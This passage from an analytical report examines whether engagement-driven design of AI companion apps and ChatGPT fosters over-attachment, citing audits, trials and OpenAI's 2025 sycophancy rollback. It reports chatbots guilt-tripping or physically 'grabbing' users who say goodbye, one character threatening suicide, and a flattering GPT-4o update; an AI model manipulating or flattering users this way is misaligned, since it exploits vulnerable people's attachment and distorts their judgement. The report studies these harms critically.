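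### Prompts, personas and the app around the model

A developer can also change a chatbot's behaviour without any training, by writing a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the conversation and usually hidden from the user. Lambert quotes Amanda Askell of Anthropic as saying that people write tests first and then find a prompt that passes them. If Lantern's test is whether users come back the next day, the prompt that passes may well include instructions for the character to be affectionate and to end each evening with an unfinished story.

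On character platforms, users write much of this text themselves when they describe a persona. Meta trained its models to follow these descriptions more closely, and Nie and colleagues report that the share of responses that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over seven versions. This helps users who want a gruff pirate, but it also makes a jealous boyfriend character more reliably jealous, so a lot depends on which characters a platform allows. Meta's system rejects any new character that fails a required safety rule, while the companion app Linky has a category for "Yandere" characters, whose love is possessive and obsessive.

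*Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five popular companion apps in November 2025, focusing mostly on the features around the conversation. Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for opening the app each day, and Linky and Paradot also gave it for switching on notifications. In the same three apps, users raised their relationship level with a character by doing certain things, and higher levels unlocked features such as greater "intimacy". Paradot told a user that the character was forming memories of their conversations, then showed an upgrade offer when the user clicked to read them. Replika's character kept a diary of what it had supposedly done while the user was away.

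A company could put all of these features around a perfectly candid model, and tests of the model alone would not detect them. How much these features change people's behaviour is less clear. Rauh and colleagues followed a script through each app, recorded the design, and searched nearly 14,000 Google Play reviews for users' accounts of the same patterns, but they did not directly test how users respond. They also sometimes disagreed about where ordinary marketing ended and manipulation began.

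Some features alter the conversation itself. Meta let its model decide when to send a picture, and the version that introduced this, along with other improvements, raised a measure of how regularly people used the characters by 2.1%. Lambert quotes OpenAI as saying that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

### How an A/B test picks the winner

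A company can A/B test a new model, prompt or notification before releasing it. In Meta's week-long tests, about 10% of users got the new version and another 10% kept the current one. Nie and colleagues compared the two groups on breadth, which is roughly how regularly people used the characters, and depth, which is how much they used them if they used them at all. Seven of the eight models released after the public launch improved on the one before, and the largest gains were 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

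Meta's reward model had strongly preferred the eighth version, but when real users tried it, engagement depth fell 2.9%. The team concluded that training had pushed too hard on an imperfect score, and limited how far later versions could go. The A/B test caught this mistake because it lowered engagement. A mistake that raised engagement would have counted as progress on the same two metrics.

Other developers use different measures. OpenAI has described small A/B tests that measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Han and colleagues suggest screening out weaker models before release, using the predicted rate of Love reactions alongside checks on safety and accuracy.

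Lantern, the invented company, is now choosing between two versions of its model and gives each to 50,000 users. The standard error in the last column is the typical gap that chance alone would produce between two identical versions.

| | Version A | Version B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users who return on a given day | 20,000 (40%) | 20,500 (41%) | 500 people, about 3 standard errors |
| Heavily attached users | 75 (0.15%) | 150 (0.30%) | 75 people, about 5 standard errors |

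Lantern's dashboard shows only the first row. The gap is three standard errors, which chance would rarely produce, so the team has good statistical grounds to think users prefer version B and releases it.

The second row is the stronger result, but Lantern would find it only by counting heavily attached users. Counting them is hard, since it would have to ask people about their sleep and their friends. If a tenth of users answered a survey, the team could expect seven or eight heavily attached people in one group and 15 in the other. That gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, so a sensible analyst might well dismiss it. A one-week test might also end before the attachment formed.

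The harm appears on the dashboard as an improvement in retention. Suppose that all 75 extra attached users now come back every day. About 30 of them would have come back on any given day anyway, so they add 45 returns, which raises retention by 0.09 of a percentage point. On the dashboard, those returns look the same as 45 returns prompted by better jokes. If Lantern has 20 million users and the test result holds for all of them, releasing version B would mean about 30,000 more people with a heavy attachment.

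But only 45 of the 500 extra returns, or 9%, came from people who became heavily attached, so most of the gain may not depend on the harm. Lantern might be able to find a version that protects users from most of the harm while keeping most of the gain.

This depends on what Lantern counts. If the 75 extra attached users spend four hours a day with the app and everyone else who returns spends half an hour, those 75 account for more than half (285) of the roughly 512 hours that version B adds each day. A company that targets time spent, or that sells credits for each message, would therefore have much more to lose by helping these users than one that targets how many users return each day.

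A single change may also have produced both results. Perhaps version B says goodnight more tenderly, which 455 people find pleasant and 75 come to depend on. Lantern could find out by testing a version C with plainer goodnights, but it has no reason to build one until somebody has counted the 75 people who became dependent.

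## Does design for engagement make users over-attached?

In the example, version B of Lantern's app is assumed to have produced 75 extra heavily attached users. Making the same claim about real companion apps requires separate evidence that companies that profit from engagement build features to keep users, that those features raise engagement, and that they also cause over-attachment. Higher engagement alone doesn't establish over-attachment, since an app could keep people talking without harming them.

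### How companion apps answer a goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, found that users said goodbye to the chatbot in roughly 12% to 23% of conversations across three sets of chat records, and more often in long conversations than in short ones. A goodbye signals that the user is about to leave, so a company that wants longer sessions could use that moment to persuade them to stay.

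To see whether this happens, the researchers audited six popular apps. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 replies to the farewell from each app, and two researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies | Showed ads | Sold premium add-ons |
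|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No | Yes |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No | Yes |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No | No |

Across the five apps that sold add-ons, 37.4% of replies were manipulative. About a third of these suggested the user was leaving too soon. Others made the companion sound neglected ("I exist solely for you, remember?"), demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the companion tried to stop the user from leaving, for instance by grabbing their arm.

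Flourish, the only app that used none of these tactics, is a wellness companion made by a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Its replies show that a companion app can let users leave without such tactics. They are weaker evidence that financial incentives explain the difference, because Flourish is a single app and its focus on mental health could explain its replies equally well. Among the other five apps, the way an app earned money did little to predict how often it used the tactics. Chai showed ads and had trained its chatbot to retain users, yet it had the lowest rate of the five.

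On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters picked at random, and some of these may have objected to a goodbye because of how a user had written them. The audit recorded only the replies, so it can't show whether a company put a tactic into a prompt, trained the model to use it by rewarding longer chats, or never noticed it.

A company is more clearly responsible for menus, prices and notifications, which users don't write. Rauh and colleagues counted 276 dark patterns in Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They defined a dark pattern as any design that, intentionally or not, steers or misinforms users for the designer's benefit and at the users' expense. In 87 cases, information was missing or misleading, often about what a subscription included. Another 100 involved how an app presented choices, such as a large "subscribe" button beside a tiny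 X for declining. The remaining 89 fitted neither group, and the researchers disagreed about them more often.

Most of these patterns were meant to get users to pay, but all five apps also prompted users to come back regularly. Some characters expressed worry when the user had been away. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. When the researchers wrote that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's character answered "Wait, please don't go!" and Linky's asked why they would do that. HiWaifu's reply was slightly guilt-inducing but ended with the character walking away. These were single messages, so they add only a little to the larger farewell audit.

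Companies that profit from engagement build features to hold on to users. It is harder to establish that the profit motive is the cause, because the comparison relies on only one company under less commercial pressure, Flourish. Researchers could test this better by repeating the farewell audit on one app before and after it changes how it earns money.

### Whether the tactics keep people talking

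De Freitas and colleagues then tested the farewells on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie gave either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave immediately or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

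| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Extra time in the chat | Extra messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

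Every manipulative reply kept people in the chat longer than the neutral one. The promise of one more thing worked best, which makes sense because it is polite to ask what the thing is. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, this promise worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15, so it didn't depend on a long conversation first.

Curiosity explained part of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after all five manipulative replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant wrote again after saying goodbye. In about three-quarters of them, the person repeated that they were leaving, often gently. One reassured Jessie, "You have been more than enough". Some of the engagement the experiment measured therefore came from people trying to leave politely.

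This is good causal evidence because the replies were randomly assigned. But the extra time was less than a minute and a half, in a single session with a chatbot that was new to every participant. Retention could even fall, since pleading and grabbing lengthened the chat but made people in the other experiment much keener to quit, whereas "one more thing" had no such effect. A company that tracked session length might keep all five replies, while one that tracked thirty-day retention would probably drop the pleading and keep the "one more thing" hook, which few users would think to complain about.

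### Whether warmth causes attachment

A British trial provides evidence that design can cause attachment. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) built five versions of one chatbot that differed in how strongly they sought a relationship with the user. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and shared supposed details of its own life, while the coldest was formal and impersonal. To vary the warmth, the researchers used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that they added to the model's internal activity to make it warmer or subtracted to make it colder. Users couldn't easily talk the chatbot out of the resulting personality, as they often can when the personality comes from a prompt.

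About 2,000 adults talked to a randomly chosen version of the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Each Friday they rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" from 0 to 100. Scores were about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions than with the relationship-avoiding ones. Sadness grew over the month with every version, and slightly faster with the more relationship-seeking ones. People who had talked to the relationship-seeking versions were also more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points.

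Meanwhile, participants at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session. Kirk and colleagues compare this with dependence on drugs or gambling, where people can keep wanting something they like less and less. By their measure, 23% of participants showed this pattern. Giving 23 people a warm version instead of a cold one would produce one extra case, and only 11 people would be needed if they also discussed personal matters instead of politics.

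The trial supports the claim about engagement in another way. Participants became most attached to a moderately warm version, halfway between the unaltered model and the warmest one, and they also found it the most engaging. A developer who released the most engaging version would therefore have picked the one people became most attached to, even without intending to increase attachment. The typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the unaltered model to this moderately warm version.

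But the trial found attachment, which can be harmless and is not the same as over-attachment. Four weeks with a warm version had no discernible effect on depression, anxiety, loneliness or social contact compared with a cold one. The trial also measured separation distress with a single question. Given the option, 44% of participants spent extra time on a final goodbye, but the warm versions did not get significantly more goodbyes overall than the cold ones.

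The trial also provides little evidence about how much people would choose to use a companion. Researchers paid people to talk for a set time, so their use couldn't grow to four hours a night. The trial tested warmth without the daily rewards, notifications and pleas to stay that come with commercial companions. A month might be too short for serious harm to develop, and an average across 2,000 people could hide harm to a few.

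### Heavy users of ChatGPT

Two studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab looked at how much people use ChatGPT. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) surveyed 4,076 users of its voice mode, some chosen at random and others from among the heaviest users. The heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say they would be upset if its voice or personality changed, though only a minority of either group considered it a friend. Automated analysis of conversations found that most users, even heavy ones, rarely showed signs of emotional use, but a small group showed them in at least half of their conversations.

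The researchers could not determine causes from these records. When someone's conversations became more emotional over time, the cause might have been ChatGPT's behaviour or something in the person's life, such as a death in the family.

They also ran a month-long trial, reported in full in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). Of the 2,539 people recruited, 981 finished. The researchers randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive, "engaging" voice, and separately to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. Everyone agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day.

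In the trial, people who used the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people and scored higher on emotional dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to talk instead of being randomly assigned an amount of time, and their reasons for talking more may also be reasons for feeling worse.

Suppose a man's partner leaves him in the second week of the trial. He starts talking to ChatGPT for half an hour every night, and by the end of the month he is lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that adjustment can't account for a break-up halfway through. His long conversations might have deepened his loneliness, eased it, or made no difference, and the correlation between use and loneliness would look much the same. The average participant used ChatGPT for about five minutes a day, and even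 the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour, so the trial provides no direct evidence about people who spend their evenings with a companion.

The results from the randomized part of the trial do not fit well with the view that engaging design causes dependence. Users of the engaging voice spent more time with it, at 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, but they were less emotionally dependent than text users who spent the same amount of time. The neutral voice, which OpenAI had made more professional and distant, was not obviously safer. Its heavy users socialized less with other people and showed more problematic use than heavy users of text.

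This doesn't show that the engaging voice is harmless. Comparing people who spent equal time leaves out any harm the voice did by making them talk longer, which is the kind of harm at issue here. It can also distort the comparison, because if the voice easily draws people into talking for six minutes a day, those who do may be ordinary users, while people who type for six minutes may have been unusually keen to begin with. Fang and colleagues also had no group that went without a chatbot, so they couldn't tell whether any version was better or worse than none.

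### A companion that seems to need care

De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that users want to give comfort as well as receive it, whereas the trials treat them as recipients. The argument draws on attachment theory, which holds that people have separate sets of motives for seeking protection when distressed and for protecting others who seem distressed. A diary or a favourite celebrity may comfort people but doesn't turn to them for help. A companion that begs the user to stay can bring out both sets of motives at once, because leaving means giving up a source of comfort and also seems like abandoning someone in need.

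Helen, the practitioner, needed to be needed, and she found it hard to give up her Thursdays with Maya. The app makes the user feel needed instead, and a lonely person may find that feeling just as hard to give up.

Some users describe companions that sought reassurance about the relationship. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, nearly all aged 18 to 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. One woman said that her companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. A man whose companion was ChatGPT, rather than a companion app, told it that he was tired of studying. It replied that this had made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it.

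Some users found it difficult to leave. One woman had decided to delete Replika after her exams because she no longer needed its support, but the farewell conversation made her doubt the decision. Another user wanted to give up the companion app Kindroid but couldn't stay away from its lifelike characters. In the worst case, a character on Character.AI said he would kill himself if the user left him. A different user had based him on a mentally ill character from a book, so the threat may have come more from the character's description than from any company's plan.

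Six of the 16 relationships had ended by the time of the interviews, so some people did leave. Chen and Hiniker recruited through online communities and by contacting people who had posted about their AI relationships, so their interviews can show how a plea for care feels to the person who receives it, but not how often such pleas keep someone from leaving.

Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to come from teenagers aged 13 to 17. The posts describe comfort, practice for real relationships and a place to explore identity, but also emotional dependence, lost friendships and trouble at school. Some posters felt guilt, a sense of obligation or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial.

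The researchers used a language model to infer these teenagers' ages from their posts, and didn't interview them. The search also favoured posts that mentioned attachment together with distress, or overuse together with recovery, so these problems are bound to be more common in this collection than among teenage users in general.

De Freitas's earlier experiments give the caregiving argument little support. Of the five manipulative replies, "Please don't leave, I need you!" kept participants chatting for the least extra time, and guilt did not explain any of it. But participants had known the companion, Jessie, for only 15 minutes, and few people feel responsible for a stranger. De Freitas therefore predicts that pleading will work better on users who are already attached. De Freitas also predicts that users who feel responsible for a companion will withdraw more from other people than equally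 attached users who don't feel responsible. If the first prediction is right, brief experiments with unfamiliar companions will underestimate the effect of pleading on the people most at risk.

### Other reasons people become attached

Lonely people may simply choose companion AI more often and become more attached to it. The trial data fit this explanation. Participants who were lonelier at the start had more emotional conversations with ChatGPT, and those who had used companion apps before ended up more dependent on it. In research that De Freitas reviews, Replika users felt closer to their companion than to anyone except a family member, whereas ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship. Replika's design could have caused that difference, or people who wanted closeness could have chosen Replika.

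Self-selection can't explain the results of the British trial, which assigned warm chatbots at random. It also doesn't rule out harm from a chatbot's design. Heavy drinkers may choose the bar with the cheapest drinks, and the low prices may still make them drink more.

Attachment can also arise without anyone intending it. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical path that begins with a task. Someone asks an AI for help with a tense email, complains about the colleague it is for, gets a kind answer and comes back the next time they are upset. The evidence comes from the 981-person trial, which asked participants before and after whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI.

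| Topic of the daily conversations | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Whatever the participant chose | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Impersonal | Little change | Little change |

Because topics were assigned at random, talking about personal matters probably caused the shift. Shi and colleagues stress that this took only five minutes a day with an ordinary assistant and no special emotional design. That is slightly overstated, because about a third of participants had the voice that OpenAI had made more emotionally engaging. Preferring to confide in an AI is also much milder than being over-attached to it. Still, the result suggests that removing every retention trick from ChatGPT would not stop people from growing attached to it. Shi and colleagues also argue that companies' interest in engagement strengthens a habit that began by accident.

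Companies' most natural defence is probably that users want warmth. They do, at least at first, and a charity would presumably make its companion warm too. One of Chen and Hiniker's interviewees paid $40 for a companion who shared his experience of autism, and he thought it was worth the money because it helped his mental health. Some attachment may be unavoidable in a product that does people good, including by relieving loneliness.

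This defence works much better for warmth than for manipulative replies to users' farewells. People stayed after Jessie's manipulative replies without enjoying it, and many kept saying they wanted to go. A developer could remove the pleading without making the companion less warm.

### What would test the weakest link

The link between engagement features and over-attachment is the weakest part of the argument. In a randomised trial, warmth increased attachment but did no measurable harm within a month. The farewells increased the time people spent, but nobody in those experiments was attached to Jessie. People who struggled to leave describe real harm, but their accounts don't show how much of it came from the app and how much from their circumstances.

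A better test would randomly divide new adult users of a real companion app into two groups. One would get the usual app, and the other would get an equally warm companion with plain goodbyes, no rewards for logging in every day and no messages saying it missed them. Taking features away is easier to justify than adding ones that might hurt people. Adding a third group with a less warm companion would show how much of any harm came from warmth alone.

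The trial would have to run for at least six months and measure both parts of over-attachment. Researchers could test whether users can loosen the bond by asking everyone to stop using the companion for a week and recording who manages it. They could measure harm by tracking sleep, work and time with friends, and by asking a friend or relative as well as the user. If the retention features cause over-attachment, it should be rarer in the group without them. If the two warm groups did equally badly, the features would matter less than the companion itself, and changing how companies earn money might not help much.

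A trial to answer this question would have to be very large. In the Lantern example, heavy attachment rose from 0.15% of users to 0.30%. A trial would need about 16,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like that, and Kirk and colleagues had about 400 for each version of their chatbot. Researchers could use fewer people if they measured dependence on a scale, but they would then learn mostly about mild attachment. Few universities could recruit 16,000 companion users per group and follow them for half a year, whereas Lantern put 50,000 people in each group for an ordinary product test.

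## Do companies fail to see the problem, or see it and carry on?

Lantern released version B of its companion app without counting the 75 extra users who became heavily attached to it. A real company might release such a version because it didn't know about the attachment, gave it little weight, or accepted it. An outsider who sees only the chatbot can't tell which.

If the cause is ignorance, Lantern never surveys its users, so the 75 people don't appear in any report. If it is discounting, a product manager runs a small survey, an analyst rightly says that the result could be due to chance, and the team moves on. If it is acceptance, the survey is big enough to settle the question, but a director reads it and still approves version B because the company needs the revenue.

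Only ignorance and discounting involve a blind spot. A director who accepts the harm sees it, so comparing that director with Helen, the therapist who kept Maya too long, would be too kind. A company can also fit more than one explanation, because an engineer may know something that no director has heard.

### How honest people discount a warning

In *Blind Spots* (2011), business ethics researchers Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel discuss motivated blindness, which means failing to notice a problem because noticing it would harm one's own interests. It usually doesn't involve lying. People look less hard for facts they would rather not find, and they scrutinize unwelcome evidence more closely than welcome evidence. Lantern releases version B on the strength of a small rise in retention, and nobody asks whether the extra visits do anyone any good. When the survey result comes in, however,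 staff discuss whether the sample was large enough.

Some of the best evidence comes from auditors, who check whether a company's published accounts are fair. The same company pays them and can replace them. In 2002, Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore described an experiment in which 139 professional auditors judged several ambiguous accounting cases. Some imagined that the company had hired them, and others that an outside party had. The first group was about 30% more likely to find that the company's accounts followed the rules, even though there was no real client or fee.

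Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Bazerman (2006) explain how such a bias can grow over a career, a process they call moral seduction. An auditor lets a doubtful figure pass one year because it is small. The next year the figure is a little larger, and objecting would mean admitting that last year's judgement was wrong. Eventually the auditor approves accounts that would once have been shocking, without ever having decided to be dishonest. But an industry can deliberately defend a conflict of interest that individuals within it may not see. Moore and colleagues explain the survival of the conflict in auditing partly by politics, since accounting firms had a lot to lose from stricter rules and lobbied against them.

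The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar drift at NASA. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines why the agency launched the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Each time, engineers analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the flights continued, so a fault that the design didn't allow for came to seem normal, a process Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

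The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued that cold weather would make the seals less reliable. They couldn't support this with the kind of numbers NASA expected, and their own managers overruled them. Vaughan concluded that managers had followed NASA's usual rules about what counted as evidence. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly risked lives to keep to a schedule.

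Almost any mistake can look like motivated blindness afterwards, which is one weakness of these theories. The explanation is more convincing if people with less at stake saw the problem sooner, and if the company demanded more proof of bad news than of good news.

### What OpenAI knew before April 2025

OpenAI is the best-documented case. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) is the company's own post-mortem of a failed update to ChatGPT. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) covers the same update and the years around it, and is based on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others spoke anonymously. People who remember giving a warning may remember it as clearer than it was.

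OpenAI's staff were arguing about companion AI in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Replika was then one of the companies building on OpenAI's language model. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote online that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, tested the model on questions about eating disorders and suicide and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance.

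Krueger and some colleagues thought it was risky to let Replika use the model, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content. Krueger told the reporters that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI therefore can't claim it was unaware of the general danger, although it seems to have been cautious at this stage.

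OpenAI measured how often people came back to ChatGPT before it studied whether they were becoming attached to it. In early 2023 it hired an audience measurement company to track how many people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, recalled that this was controversial because researchers had cared about impressive demonstrations, not how many people used them. By April 2025 the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure.

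The company's first study of users' emotional well-being, conducted with the MIT Media Lab, began only in the autumn of 2024, prompted by a new voice mode. Outside testers had thanked the voice mode more often than the text version, and some told it "I'll miss you" when testing ended.

The study found that the heaviest users were also the loneliest, and OpenAI's safety researchers suggested that ChatGPT should nudge people in marathon sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. The researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and the idea lapsed for months. The critics had a point, since the study couldn't show that long use caused loneliness. But as at Lantern, where the analyst also made a fair point about statistics, nobody then collected better data. A suggestion to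 take a break hardly needed strong proof anyway, because it barely inconveniences a user, and OpenAI could have tried it in an A/B test like any other feature.

OpenAI published the findings in March 2025. That month Sam Altman, the chief executive, and other leaders received a flood of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked a few lieutenants to look into it. OpenAI didn't know how common such conversations were, because its investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress or self-harm.

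### The update that won its test

For the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, engineers built many candidates and A/B tested a handful. According to four employees, users preferred the answers from one candidate, called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH, and a member told the reporters that it had felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language.

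The two accounts differ on how clear this warning was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. It also said staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. The difference matters because managers can more easily overrule vague unease in good faith than a fault that testers have named.

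OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy test that could settle the question. The safety checks that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the process. Its competitor Anthropic had built a sycophancy test in 2022. OpenAI's managers had good numbers but uneasy testers, much as NASA's managers had, and they finished releasing HH on 25 April.

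Good numbers should not have reassured anyone about this particular fault, even though going by them sounds sensible. An invented example shows why. Out of 1,000 updates, 100 are too flattering. The testers feel uneasy about 60 of those and, because they are fussy, also feel uneasy about 180 of the 900 sound updates. An update that makes them uneasy therefore has a 60 in 240, or 25%, chance of being too flattering, compared with 10% for all updates.

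Suppose that flattering updates win 80% of their A/B tests, because users like flattery, and sound ones win 50%. Among the updates that make testers uneasy and then win, 48 are flattering and 90 are sound, so the chance that such an update is flattering rises to about 35%. Experiments by Cheng, Ibrahim and their colleagues suggest that users do like flattery. If so, the win in the A/B test gave managers a further reason to listen to the testers.

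Users saw the problem immediately. ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses, and when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it said the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night and began a full rollback on Monday. Its engineers found that they had given too much weight in training to the exchanges users liked.

In its 2 May post-mortem, OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and wrote that its testers had been picking up on "a blind spot in our other evals and metrics". The gap in its measurements was real, but by OpenAI's own account, people had heard a warning and decided to go ahead because users liked the model. Adding a sycophancy test fills the gap but doesn't guarantee that the same people will weigh the next unmeasured warning any better.

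The rollback also restored a model with a milder form of the same problem, a version from late March called GG. In its post-mortem, OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back no further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding.

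This is the clearest sign of acceptance in OpenAI's record for that spring. Someone knew that GG was too flattering and judged its other qualities worth keeping. But on this account, OpenAI was protecting the model's ability, so a charity that ran ChatGPT to help students might have made the same choice.

The choice may have harmed users. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. One of the dead was Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California whose parents later sued OpenAI. These cases can't show how much of the harm came from the model's flattery, or how many of the crises would have happened with an earlier model.

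### A safer model and a growth target

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 its default model in place of GPT-4o. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. The advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT lab also found improvement, but not in how the model responded to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

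Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI also used a sample of conversations to estimate that 0.07% of users might be experiencing psychosis or mania and that 0.15% seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT. With 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, that is 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Heightened attachment isn't necessarily over-attachment, but OpenAI now had roughly the kind of data that Lantern never collected.

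Some users complained that GPT-5 was cold and that they felt they had lost a friend. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying ChatGPT users. In mid-October, Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", so ChatGPT could be friendlier again. Users could choose its personality, and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

That same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees described it to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI was facing its greatest competitive pressure yet, and that the new, safer version of the chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo of goals, including increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

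A growth target isn't evidence of harm, since daily users might rise because new people sign up or because ChatGPT gets better at spreadsheets. The reasoning around this target makes it more troubling. About two months after the company released a model that was safer for vulnerable people, the head of the product was treating the model's lack of appeal as an emergency and had a growth target for fixing it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention no target for reducing the 0.15%.

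The target is also consistent with OpenAI's promise, three months later, that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. Someone who confides in ChatGPT for four hours every night adds one to the day's active users, as does someone who asks it to convert ounces to grams. OpenAI could keep its promise and still gain from the first person's inability to stay away.

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told the reporters that the company pays attention to whether users return because this "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". Often it does, as in Chai's experiment, where people came back more when the replies needed less redoing. But a return rate alone can't show whether the engagement is healthy. OpenAI could make a better case by publishing its attachment figure next to the return rate for every release. If returns rose while attachment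 fell, that would be good evidence that the engagement is healthy.

### What OpenAI did at some cost to itself

OpenAI would probably not have published the post-mortem if commercial incentives had completely determined its judgement. In it, the company admitted overruling its own testers, and people suing OpenAI can now quote that admission. OpenAI had to say something after a week of ridicule, but a vaguer statement would have been easier.

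OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before releases and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. These promises address the right weakness, because they would give the testers' unease some formal weight. OpenAI appears to have acted on them, since it later released GPT-5, which some of its keenest users disliked.

OpenAI also retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, despite protests from attached users. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that thousands of messages about the model arrived during a live podcast with Altman, and that some users were trying to rebuild it on their own computers. GPT-4o's remaining users had been paying customers since the previous August, and their attachment should have made them unusually likely to keep paying. If OpenAI had cared only about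 retention, it could have kept the model available to them.

The sacrifice was small, however, because OpenAI put GPT-4o's daily users at only 0.1% of all ChatGPT users. Quiroz-Gutierrez calculated that this was about 100,000 people, based on an estimate of 100 million daily users. It would be about 800,000 if the percentage refers to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. OpenAI was also facing five wrongful death lawsuits by November 2025, so its lawyers may have wanted to retire GPT-4o as much as its safety team did.

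It is also unclear how to judge OpenAI's delay in removing GPT-4o. The company kept the model for almost ten months after the failed update, despite knowing it was too agreeable. That looks bad, but attached users can be badly hurt when a companion disappears overnight, and the first attempt to remove the model, in August, gave them almost no warning. A therapist who had let a client become dependent would also be wrong to stop seeing them without preparing them first.

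### What the states say OpenAI knew

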